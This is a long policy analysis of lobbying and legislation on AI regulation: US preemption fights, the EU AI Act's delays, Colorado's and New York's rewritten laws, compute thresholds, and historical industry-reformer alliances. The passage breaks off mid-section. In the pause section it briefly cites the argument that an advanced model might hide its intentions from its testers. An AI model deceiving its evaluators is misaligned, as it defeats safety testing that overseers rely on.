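Private meetings are harder to study. In May 2026 a nonprofit arm of ITI took a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days of briefings and dinners with executives of technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Dell. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reports that the aides included senior lawyers on the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they returned, two House members published a draft federal AI law that would override some state laws, and ITI praised it. The draft ran to 269 pages and people in Washington had expected it for some time, so its main terms must have been settled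 before the trip, which is better evidence of the industry's access than of its influence on the text.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Since the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the industry's main aim in Washington has been preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. For example, Congress might require developers to have their safety practices audited once a year, while a state requires two audits. The state could not enforce its second audit if the federal rule were a ceiling, but it could if the rule were a floor, and developers in states that had required no audit would then need one.

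President Trump first tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this point at each step that followed. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state even if no court rules. Colorado replaced its AI act with a weaker one in May 2026, while suits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were pending.

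In a framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". CCIA welcomed the framework and EPIC condemned it the same day. The industry also fought state bills one at a time. CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut at a hearing in March and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to explain publicly how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage. Independent auditors would examine large developers twice a year, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day. In return, the draft would bar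 states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI.

The draft therefore offered safety advocates more federal regulation than they had ever had, in exchange for overriding state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Most of the safety groups that commented rejected it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps lead Public First, calling preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the attention to catastrophic risk but still opposed overriding the states.

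The draft would also have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a state law on labelling AI-generated content. Authors and artists would have lost those summaries, and little else in the bill concerned them. Safety advocates and industries threatened by AI had different reasons to oppose the same clause.

Preemption might have outlasted its three-year limit, although the industry would have had to win another vote around 2029. Congress passed a stopgap extension of copyright in 1962 and followed it with eight more. By then, developers would have built their compliance work around the federal rules, and states would have had no frontier safety laws of their own in operation to defend.

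Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It covers only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which requires a very large number of chips. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, protect children, regulate people who use AI and set conditions on their own purchases. Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, not including CCIA.

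On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary of a new version with "floor preemption", which would let state laws survive if they protect the public more than the federal one. The election is a plausible reason for the change, because a Democratic majority has less need to offer Republicans and the industry a ceiling on state protections. But safety groups had been pressing Trahan since before the June draft, and one had paid for advertisements in her home state, so the election may only have added to reasons she already had.

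A floor would give the industry little of what it sought, because developers would take on new federal duties and still have to follow any stricter state law. The remaining argument would be over which state laws are more protective. For example, a state might require fewer audits but publish all the results. Whoever decides whether that is stronger or weaker than the federal rule would have much of the power that the ceiling would have given to Congress. The full text of the new version is not yet public.

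### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's main economic argument is that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, published the estimate in November 2025. About $561 billion of the total is extra tax revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA reasons that state laws slow the adoption of AI, which holds back productivity and leaves less income to tax.

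The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for each dollar the economy produces, so an extra $561 billion in tax implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the decade, a little under 1 percent of US output. That is a large effect to attribute to state AI laws. If the laws slow adoption only half as much as Wagener assumed, the extra revenue falls to about $280 billion, and if they do not slow it, there is none. The $561 billion estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent body has produced a similar one.

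CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, but states enacted only 131 (12 percent). State AI laws cover subjects as different as political deepfakes, automated hiring and privacy. A ban on deepfakes gives a hospital or a bank no reason to delay using AI. An estimate of government revenue also leaves out any harm that the laws prevent, such as fraud or unfair rejection of job applicants.

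The $600 billion estimate is also a poor guide to the FRONTIER Act, because it is for a much broader kind of preemption. Most of the assumed gain comes from businesses adopting AI sooner, and the laws most likely to slow adoption are those on how businesses use AI. The bill would leave those laws in place and override only rules on the developers of the very largest models.

The argument resembles the one for extending copyright in 1998, when supporters pointed to the balance of trade. In both cases an industry presented its own gain as a gain to the nation, and the claim was partly true. Different rules in 50 states do cost companies money, and customers pay some of that cost. How much is an empirical question, and the best-known estimate comes from the party with the most to gain.

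### Lobbying over the European AI Act

AI developers lobbied over the European Union's AI Act, which was likely to pass in some form. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for a system that ranked job applicants and hardly any for one that recommended films. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which can do both tasks. Time magazine revealed in 2023 that OpenAI had sent European officials a paper the year before, arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

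The European Parliament voted in June 2023 to put duties directly on the developers of foundation models. More than 150 executives, from companies including Siemens and Airbus, warned in a letter that the rules would drive innovative companies out of Europe. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Two European start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had argued that strict rules would leave the market to American companies. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and owned shares in the company.

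Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also test them for serious risks and report incidents. These duties are binding, so the three governments did not get what they had asked for. But developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that they help to write, and the act exempts developers who publish their models openly from some of the paperwork unless the models are very large. Mistral had published its early models openly. Authors, publishers and music companies won a requirement that developers respect European copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

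Every organised group therefore got something, much as restaurants and librarians did from the 1998 copyright act. The safety rules survived, and might not have if the companies could have dictated the result. It is less clear how much the lobbying softened them, because the French and German governments wanted successful AI companies of their own and might have resisted strict rules without being asked. In February 2024, before the Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several members complained that they had been misled by arguments for protecting an independent European company.

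In *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2024), Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith used responses to the Commission's public consultations to examine a wider set of interests. Every kind of organisation supported some regulation. Businesses wanted looser rules than the others, and the gap was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. The responses record the positions that organisations chose to state in public, not what they obtained.

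### How well the theory fits

Olson's theory accurately predicts who organised. A handful of people, each with enough at stake to pay without waiting for others, supplied most of Leading the Future's money. But the theory does not predict a well-funded opposition. AI safety rules concentrate their costs on a few and spread their benefits widely, so almost nobody should have paid for a campaign supporting them. Yet one of the companies the rules would bind paid for much of that campaign, and teachers' unions and technology workers also contributed. Baumgartner's team often found wealthy interests on both sides of other issues.

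The team also found that money works better for blocking a law than for getting one passed. The companies have failed to get preemption of state AI laws, which requires a new federal statute. Supporters of strict federal rules have also failed to get them. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to review the most advanced models before release, but only if the developers agree. As long as Congress passes nothing, developers have no binding federal safety duties, which the companies want to preserve, and states can still impose their own, which supporters of strict rules are defending.

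Congress did not pass preemption in 2026, which does not fit the earlier research. In Baumgartner's sample, the position of the president's administration had a larger effect than either side's wealth. The Trump administration has backed preemption since December 2025 with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission, and its party controlled both chambers throughout 2026. The study's two-year window has not closed, but the next House is less likely to pass preemption.

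Culpepper's argument about salience explains more of the industry's defeats. In a June 2026 survey of more than 6,000 people, cited by Rogelberg, AI ranked 29th among 39 issues in importance to voters, although no other issue had risen as much. In November, 56 percent of voters in an exit poll called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. The two figures are not comparable because the first ranks issues against one another. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, point out that more voters named corruption and the cost of living, and conclude that AI's effect on the congressional results is unclear.

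Candidates seemed to find the subject useful. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two advertisements that mentioned Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against those companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so it has an interest in a high count. But the industry's own committees seem to have a similar view of what voters think. Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) found that one of their advertisements praised a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's movement, and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Such advertisements can help a friendly candidate without reminding voters of AI.

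The industry won mostly where fewer people were watching. Nvidia kept its access to Chinese buyers through a defence bill and a presidential decision, and Colorado's legislature weakened the state's AI law under threat of litigation. Industries threatened by AI won their voice and therapy laws in similar settings, with little opposition. This short list may omit the clearest cases, because clauses won without a fight seldom reach the news. It still suggests which parts of the FRONTIER Act to watch. Voters may notice whether Congress overrides state AI laws, but few will follow how the final text defines a "more protective" law or which models fall below 10²⁶ operations.

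## How have the first AI laws fared since they were passed?

After an AI law passes, companies that opposed it can still ask for a later start date, fewer duties or repeal. Companies and their allies have made such requests about President Biden's executive order of October 2023, Colorado's AI Act, the European Union's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. All four have changed since they were first written. Only the EU act has parts that took effect on schedule and still apply, mainly its list of banned practices and its rules for general-purpose models.

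| Rule | Adopted | Original start | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 30 October 2023 | At once | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act | May 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Replaced in May 2026; the new act starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | June 2024 | February 2025 | Began on time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | June 2024 | 2 August 2026 (2027 for AI inside products) | Starts 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI inside products) |
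| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | Duties 2 August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | Both began on time |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 90 days after signature | Rewritten; starts 1 January 2027 |

### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order required developers of the largest models to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, safety tests and precautions against theft. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump that month and named AI policy among their reasons. Trump revoked the order on the day he took office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

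President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI with one signature. He didn't need to get a bill through committee, overcome a Senate filibuster or compensate anyone. There was also no regulation to repeal, because the Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 requiring quarterly reports but never finished it. Lobbying was probably not decisive, because the order was a partisan target and an incoming president could easily end it.

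The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to test models, lasted longer. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and kept it as a point of contact for developers who volunteer their models for testing. The government dropped the reporting duty, which was the only part that placed a burden on developers.

### Colorado's law never took effect

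Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers and large businesses had to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, assess risks regularly and publish how they used AI. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it and then almost immediately joined its sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, in a letter promising to change it, citing the technology industry's concerns.

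The legislature failed to agree on changes in its 2025 session, so Polis called a special session that August. In *Colorado's AI Act*, Simon counted four competing bills and more than 150 lobbyists, or three for every two legislators. Rodriguez thought he had a deal among consumer groups, educators, unions and businesses, but Kiowa County Press quotes him saying that the technology industry rejected it "overnight". The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the deal "fell short". Representative Brianna Titone, who withdrew her sponsorship, blamed the companies' refusal to accept any liability, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The legislature moved the law's start date from February to June 2026 and changed nothing else.

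In April 2026 xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit, the first time it had done so against a state's AI rules. The department argued that the law itself compelled discrimination, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Weiser agreed to suspend enforcement while legislators worked on a replacement. The court's order let xAI renew its challenge once Colorado adopted new rules or a new law (HR Dive, 2026), so legislators bargained under the threat of further litigation.

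The replacement came from a working group that Polis had convened on the recommendation of the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Its meetings were not fully public. Rodriguez introduced the bill on 1 May, the Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

The new act drops the duties to prevent discrimination and assess risks. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), businesses must still tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the software's part in it. People can correct false data and ask for a human to reconsider. Woodruff (2026) reports in *'Massive amounts of money' doomed Colorado's landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* that Rodriguez told a committee the bill was "whittled down to no testing, no requirements"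 and blamed "massive amounts of money" from technology companies.

Rodriguez was explaining his own retreat, so he had reason to blame money. He also cited the Trump administration's hostility to state regulation. The list of witnesses complicates his account. The American Civil Liberties Union, teachers, hospitals and the state's technology association all supported the bill. The Chamber of Commerce, a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports asked for amendments, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026). Consumer advocates may have supported the bill because they thought it was a fair deal, or because they feared losing everything. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for it, arguing that some regulation was better than none.

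Pressure on the law continued after the vote. In October the attorney general's office published draft rules and said it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise was not binding. He asked that the duties start at least 12 months after the final rules, which would mean late 2027 or beyond. He also wanted a narrower test for when software "materially influences" a decision, which would reduce the number of decisions the act covers.

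### Europe postponed one half of its act

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The largest part, covering high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules.

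Industry lobbyists got part of what they wanted. The European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" of amendments in November 2025, and the new text took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It delayed those rules by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for AI inside products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The omnibus also stops the act from applying directly to machinery and leaves the Commission to add AI requirements under separate machinery law. Where the rules for toys, lifts or medical devices already contain similar requirements, the Commission may limit the act's application.

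The companies had a practical argument as well as a commercial one. The technical standards that would tell a bank or a manufacturer how to comply were not ready, as Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. European leaders had also been calling for less regulation since Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's lagging competitiveness. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the act overregulates, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because companies will face much the same duties later. If she is right, Europe has so far delayed its high-risk rules without substantially weakening them. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that digital-rights groups said the wider deregulation drive went too far, while industry said it was too slow.

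Some rules became stricter. The omnibus bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a larger role in enforcement. The office's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

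Olson's theory would have predicted the reverse, because the duties that kept their dates fall on a handful of AI developers, which can organise more easily than the thousands of employers, banks and manufacturers whose duties were postponed. But most of those developers are American, and the firms that wanted the high-risk delay employ people in every member state. Callander argues that political power depends partly on where a group's voters live, and this fits the outcome better than Olson's argument about group size.

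### New York's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing any that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology trade groups and venture capital investors opposed it.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it the following year, as the state's governors often do. Its sponsors had accepted a text based largely on SB 53, the transparency law that California passed that September. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and limited the main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual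 revenue. Developers must still publish their safety practices and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them.

The negotiations were private, so it is hard to say how much of the change the industry caused. Hochul had her own reason to want one set of rules across two large states, and President Trump had ordered his administration to attack "onerous" state laws about a week before she signed. The gentler text has since spread, and states that copy it also adopt its compromises. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed a bill modelled on the California and New York laws (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

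### Erosion and extension

Copyright owners got legislatures to extend their rights in old songs, and AI companies got them to delay the start of their duties under AI rules. The public lost out in both cases. Copyright expanded because the organised groups benefited from it, while the AI rules were weakened or delayed because the organised groups bore the costs.

A law's start date is also easy to attack. Before a law applies, nobody has received a notice, won an appeal or avoided an accident because of it, so nobody can miss it. Companies have also spent little on compliance, so they lack a reason that some might later have to defend the law. Colorado's act never took effect. Legislators can postpone a law repeatedly for the same reasons, much as Congress repeatedly passed temporary copyright extensions in the 1960s.

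Suppose instead that a law made developers pay $200 million a year to 500 publishers. A one-year delay would cost each publisher $400,000, and publishers would probably have sent their own lobbyists to Denver. A safety law could gain similar defenders by requiring outside audits, since the auditing firms would want to protect their fees. But those firms would be just as keen to keep the audits after better methods had made them pointless, which would make the law's mistakes harder to fix.

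### How a number goes out of date

Several AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain number of arithmetic operations. Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶, as do the California and New York laws and the FRONTIER Act in Congress. The EU uses 10²⁵. Lawmakers like these thresholds because developers know the figure before training starts, whereas nobody can measure in advance how dangerous a model will be.

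A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶. With 20,000 such chips running at half their top speed, the job takes

10²⁶ ÷ (20,000 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds,

or 116 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it costs about $110 million, so the threshold reaches only rich developers. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training run costs $28 million after five years and $7 million after ten. The rule would then bind many smaller companies whose models were nowhere near the most advanced.

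The same threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount they need halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, which is under the American threshold, and about 6 × 10²⁴ in 2027, which is under the European one. Developers can also train a small model on a stronger model's answers, or let a model work longer on each problem after training.

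Lawmakers therefore have to choose between lowering the threshold over time, to cover every model with a given dangerous ability, and raising it, to cover only the few leading companies. New York's revenue test targets the leading companies more directly, but it exempts a start-up with little revenue from the law's main duties even if its model is very capable.

Colorado's law regulates uses of AI, so it covers a decision about a loan whatever software makes it. This approach makes the law vague, which is why the US Chamber is now contesting the words "materially influence". The law would also do little about a model that is dangerous before anyone uses it for such a decision.

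The existing texts contain several ways of keeping rules current:

- **Delegated updates.** The EU act tells the Commission to adjust its threshold as chips and methods improve, and either the Parliament or the Council can block a change within three months. The number is also only a presumption. A developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department similar power over its threshold, but that power vanished with the order.
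- **Review dates.** California's SB 53 asks a state department for yearly advice on its definitions, which the legislature is free to ignore. The EU act requires a general evaluation by August 2029 and every four years after that.
- **Expiry.** Colorado's new act gives companies 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, but only until 2030.

Delegation looks like the best way to keep a numerical threshold up to date, because no legislature will vote on it every year. But it also moves the debate to an agency that gets little public attention, and the agency can use the power to weaken the law. The omnibus already lets the Commission narrow the high-risk rules where other product laws overlap with them. The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects,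 whereas under an ordinary sunset clause it would expire unless lawmakers renewed it.

Review dates seem to matter less. The European Commission proposed amending the EU AI Act through its digital omnibus 15 months after the act came into force and years before the first general evaluation, so the scheduled evaluation did not stop companies from getting the text reopened early.

Colorado put an expiry date on the grace period for companies but not on consumer protections such as the right to an explanation. Companies will need a new vote to keep the grace period after 2029. Rodriguez compared the longer version in the working group's draft, up to 90 days, to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". PYMNTS reported that the expiry date remained contentious as the bill advanced, which suggests that industry understood its value. Research on who wins renewals of sunset clauses suggests that companies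 may well get an extension.

### Should the first law be strict?

Dickinson argues against early, specific rules partly because procedural requirements make rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies stop updating rules and issue informal guidance instead, which lawyers call ossification. Regulators also have to guess which designs will matter, and a wrong guess can lock in early designs and discourage experiments. The Commerce Department's unfinished reporting rule and the missing European standards are examples of the slowness. In Europe, lawmakers set a deadline for compliance before anyone had settled what compliance required.

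Legislatures, however, moved quickly when organised firms wanted relief. After two years of stalemate, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI act within two weeks of seeing the new bill, and the EU amended its own act within nine months of the Commission's proposal. Rules that burden a few companies seem less likely to become hard to change than rules that benefit them. Dickinson's warning better fits laws like the 1998 copyright extension, which nobody with money wanted to change.

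Supporters of strict rules can argue that a bold first draft leads to a stronger law after bargaining, because a sponsor who starts with disclosure alone has little to give up. New York started with a ban on dangerous releases and ended with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The EU kept its binding duties for the largest models despite a request to pause them.

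Colorado's AI act is the best evidence for the other side. Its broad duties alarmed hospitals, banks, schools and small businesses as well as technology companies, which gave its opponents greater numbers and local votes. The act then faced a federal lawsuit and went unenforced for two years. Nobody learned whether its risk assessments would have reduced discrimination, because no company had to complete the required assessments. A narrower act that took effect in 2025 might have produced evidence for a stronger one.

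Whether an AI law takes effect on schedule may depend on how many organised groups it affects. New York's and California's laws and the EU's rules for general-purpose models place their heaviest duties on a few very large companies, and those duties have mostly kept their start dates or taken effect. Colorado's original act and the EU's high-risk rules covered thousands of businesses, and legislators postponed both. This is only a pattern in a few cases, and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

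### Could a pause become permanent?

Some safety advocates want governments to pause the training of more powerful AI models. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that such a pause might never end. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date. If officials require proof that a new model is safe, he reasoned, developers may be unable to supply it for decades, since a model might hide its intentions from its testers. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so lifting it would let developers make a sudden leap, which would make governments more reluctant to lift it. People who feared for their jobs could also campaign to keep it.

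Barnett pointed to Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on its older nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and later closed its whole nuclear industry. The example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and had extended the plants' lives only a few months before the accident. The moratorium therefore returned the country to a policy with long-standing organised support. Barnett also listed moratoriums that ended quickly, including the 1974 halt to some genetic engineering experiments.

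In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 dialogue, a participant called antra, from the group Anima Labs, doubts that governments could restrict the training of new models for more than three or four years before somebody broke the rules. Antra argues that a country gains little from a secret nuclear weapon, because deterrence requires others to know about it, but a secret AI system is useful every day. Antra adds that research on better methods needs fairly few chips, and that the threat of regulation would scatter computing power into black markets.

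One of Barnett's own examples supports antra. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed less than three years later, in 1961. The 1963 treaty banning above-ground tests has lasted far longer, partly because other countries can detect such tests from far away. Very large training runs are also hard to hide, since they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. But a pause defined by a fixed number of operations would become easier to evade as methods improved.

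The first AI laws are only indirect evidence of how long a pause on AI training would last, because none of them stopped anyone from training a model. They required reports, tests and explanations, and organised opponents still delayed or weakened most of them within two years. A pause would cost developers far more, so they would fight it harder. On this record, a pause looks more likely to collapse early than to become permanent, particularly if it rests on a president's order.

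A pause on more capable AI models could last longer than Colorado's AI law. It would probably follow a serious accident, when public attention would be much higher than it was in Colorado, and referendum research suggests that outright bans, which legislators cannot easily adjust gradually, last longer than most policies. Some groups could also come to benefit from a pause. Antra predicts that "all the rent-seekers" would join the campaign for regulation. If studios, law firms or unions came to rely on the ban, they would have the same reason to defend it that songwriters had to defend copyright.

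Barnett and antra can both be right. Antra also considers lifting a pause "virtually impossible" politically, so the ban could remain law while secret laboratories and other countries kept developing AI. The dialogue's author began as an advocate of a pause and became more wary of one, but still wanted governments to work out the terms before an accident forced them to act. An expiry date would address Barnett's fear, but it would also make an early collapse more likely, because developers would need to block only one renewal.

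## What happened when reformers joined forces with an industry before?

Safety advocates would not be the first reformers to work with an industry. In 1977 American environmentalists and coal producers backed the same clean-air rule. In 2009 leading health groups and the largest American cigarette maker backed the same tobacco law. In between, the world's biggest producer of ozone-destroying chemicals came to support a treaty limiting them. All three measures passed, but the reformers got far more of what they wanted from the treaty than from the two laws.

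### Environmentalists and high-sulphur coal, 1977

Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which harms the lungs and causes acid rain. In 1971 the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited new coal-fired power plants to 1.2 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million BTU, a unit of heat. A power company could meet the limit either by buying low-sulphur coal, most of it from the West, or by burning high-sulphur coal, mostly from the Midwest and northern Appalachia, and installing a scrubber, which chemically removes sulphur from the exhaust.

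Producers of high-sulphur coal feared that their customers would switch to western coal, so they first joined the power companies in seeking weaker limits. Then they saw that a more expensive rule would suit them better, because if every new plant needed a scrubber whatever coal it burned, a power company in Ohio would have no reason to pay for coal from Wyoming.

Environmental groups wanted scrubbers because power companies had found ways to avoid cutting their emissions. Some companies proposed chimneys up to 1,000 feet high, which would spread the pollution farther away, and others proposed burning cleaner fuel only when the weather trapped smoke near the ground. In 1976 the Sierra Club and two Navajo chapters asked the EPA to make new plants remove 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. This would also have protected clean western air from plants that could meet the 1971 limit without a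 scrubber.

The story Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler tell in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) is close to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. By their account, the scrubber requirement got little scrutiny. House committee staff put it into a report explaining the bill while the power companies were busy fighting rules for regions with clean air. The final 1977 law required the EPA to set a percentage reduction in emissions as well as a ceiling. The conference report on the law, as quoted in the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), listed "maximizing the use of locally available fuel" among the law's purposes. The law gave environmentalists continuous controls on new plants and protected coal producers' market.

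The alliance broke up when the EPA chose the numbers. A scrubber that removes 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide lets 10 percent through, so under the old ceiling of 1.2 pounds, a plant with one could burn coal that would otherwise release up to 12 pounds, which includes nearly all American coal. EPA analysts proposed lowering the ceiling to 0.55 pounds and letting companies choose how to meet it. They expected this to cut pollution in the East more than requiring 90 percent scrubbing everywhere would, and to cost hundreds of millions of dollars less. But under the lower ceiling, even a plant with a 90 percent scrubber could burn only coal below 5.5 pounds, unless it washed some of the sulphur out first. Environmental groups counted the lower ceiling as a victory, while coal producers joined the power companies to oppose it.

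The EPA's final rule of June 1979 kept the 1.2-pound ceiling. It required 90 percent removal, or as little as 70 percent for plants that emitted less than 0.6 pounds. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, arguing that the agency had given in to political pressure over the ceiling, and the National Coal Association intervened on the other side. The court upheld the rule.

Ackerman and Hassler argued that the rule would cost the public tens of billions of dollars to reach goals that the EPA could have reached "more cheaply, more quickly, and more surely by other means" (quoted in Brady (1982), *Clean Coal/Dirty Air, Bruce A. Ackerman and William T. Hassler*). In Brady's account, they thought Congress should have set a goal for clean air and held the agency to it, but Congress tried to choose the method instead. The rule also applied only to new plants. This made new plants so expensive that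 companies had a reason to keep their old, dirtier ones running, according to the summary of the book in Reason's *Political Pollution*.

Smith and Randle (1981), who had worked on the issue at the EPA, replied in *Comment on Beyond the New Deal* that most of the book's criticism applied to a 1978 proposal for 90 percent removal everywhere, not to the sliding scale the agency adopted. They cited forecasts that the final rule would cut national emissions in 1995 by 14 percent compared with the 1971 rule, and by 3 percent in the Midwest. They also thought a scrubber requirement was easier to enforce, because a company that has paid for a scrubber saves little by not using it, whereas one that depends on low-sulphur coal can save money by quietly burning something cheaper.

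The reply shows that the final rule was better than Ackerman and Hassler allowed, although Smith had managed one of the studies it relied on. But the improvement came from officials who found a cheaper process, dry scrubbing, which no American power plant was yet using, and it owed little to the alliance. The same forecasts showed emissions in the Midwest rising slightly if dry scrubbing cost as much as the older method. Smith and Randle's own figures also show that scrubbing clean coal was wasteful. Removing a ton of sulphur dioxide cost about $333 at a plant burning typical midwestern coal and about $2,000 at one burning very low-sulphur western coal with an ordinary scrubber.

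The alliance did not create the exemption for old plants, which dated from 1970, but the scrubber rule made it more valuable. NYU Law's *A Law's Tragic Flaw* describes research by Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, who found that power companies kept old coal plants open decades longer than legislators had expected. They estimated that emissions from those plants caused hundreds of thousands of deaths.

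In 1990 Congress dealt with the old plants. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* describes a permanent cut of 10 million tons in annual sulphur dioxide emissions, which were then about 20 million tons. Companies received tradable permits and could choose how to reduce emissions, including by switching to low-sulphur coal. Congress also removed the percentage requirement from the statute, 13 years after coal producers had won it, on condition that new plants would not be allowed to pollute more than before. High-sulphur coal kept some protection because plants that installed scrubbers early could earn extra permits. But the Senate rejected a plan to pay miners who lost their jobs, by a single vote.

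### Health groups and Philip Morris, 2009

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the power to regulate cigarettes. The tobacco companies sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that power. A month before the ruling, Philip Morris, one of the companies that had fought the FDA, announced that it now wanted FDA regulation. *Thank You for Regulating*, a law review article written before Congress acted, reports that some health advocates believed in the company's change of heart and others saw only self-interest.

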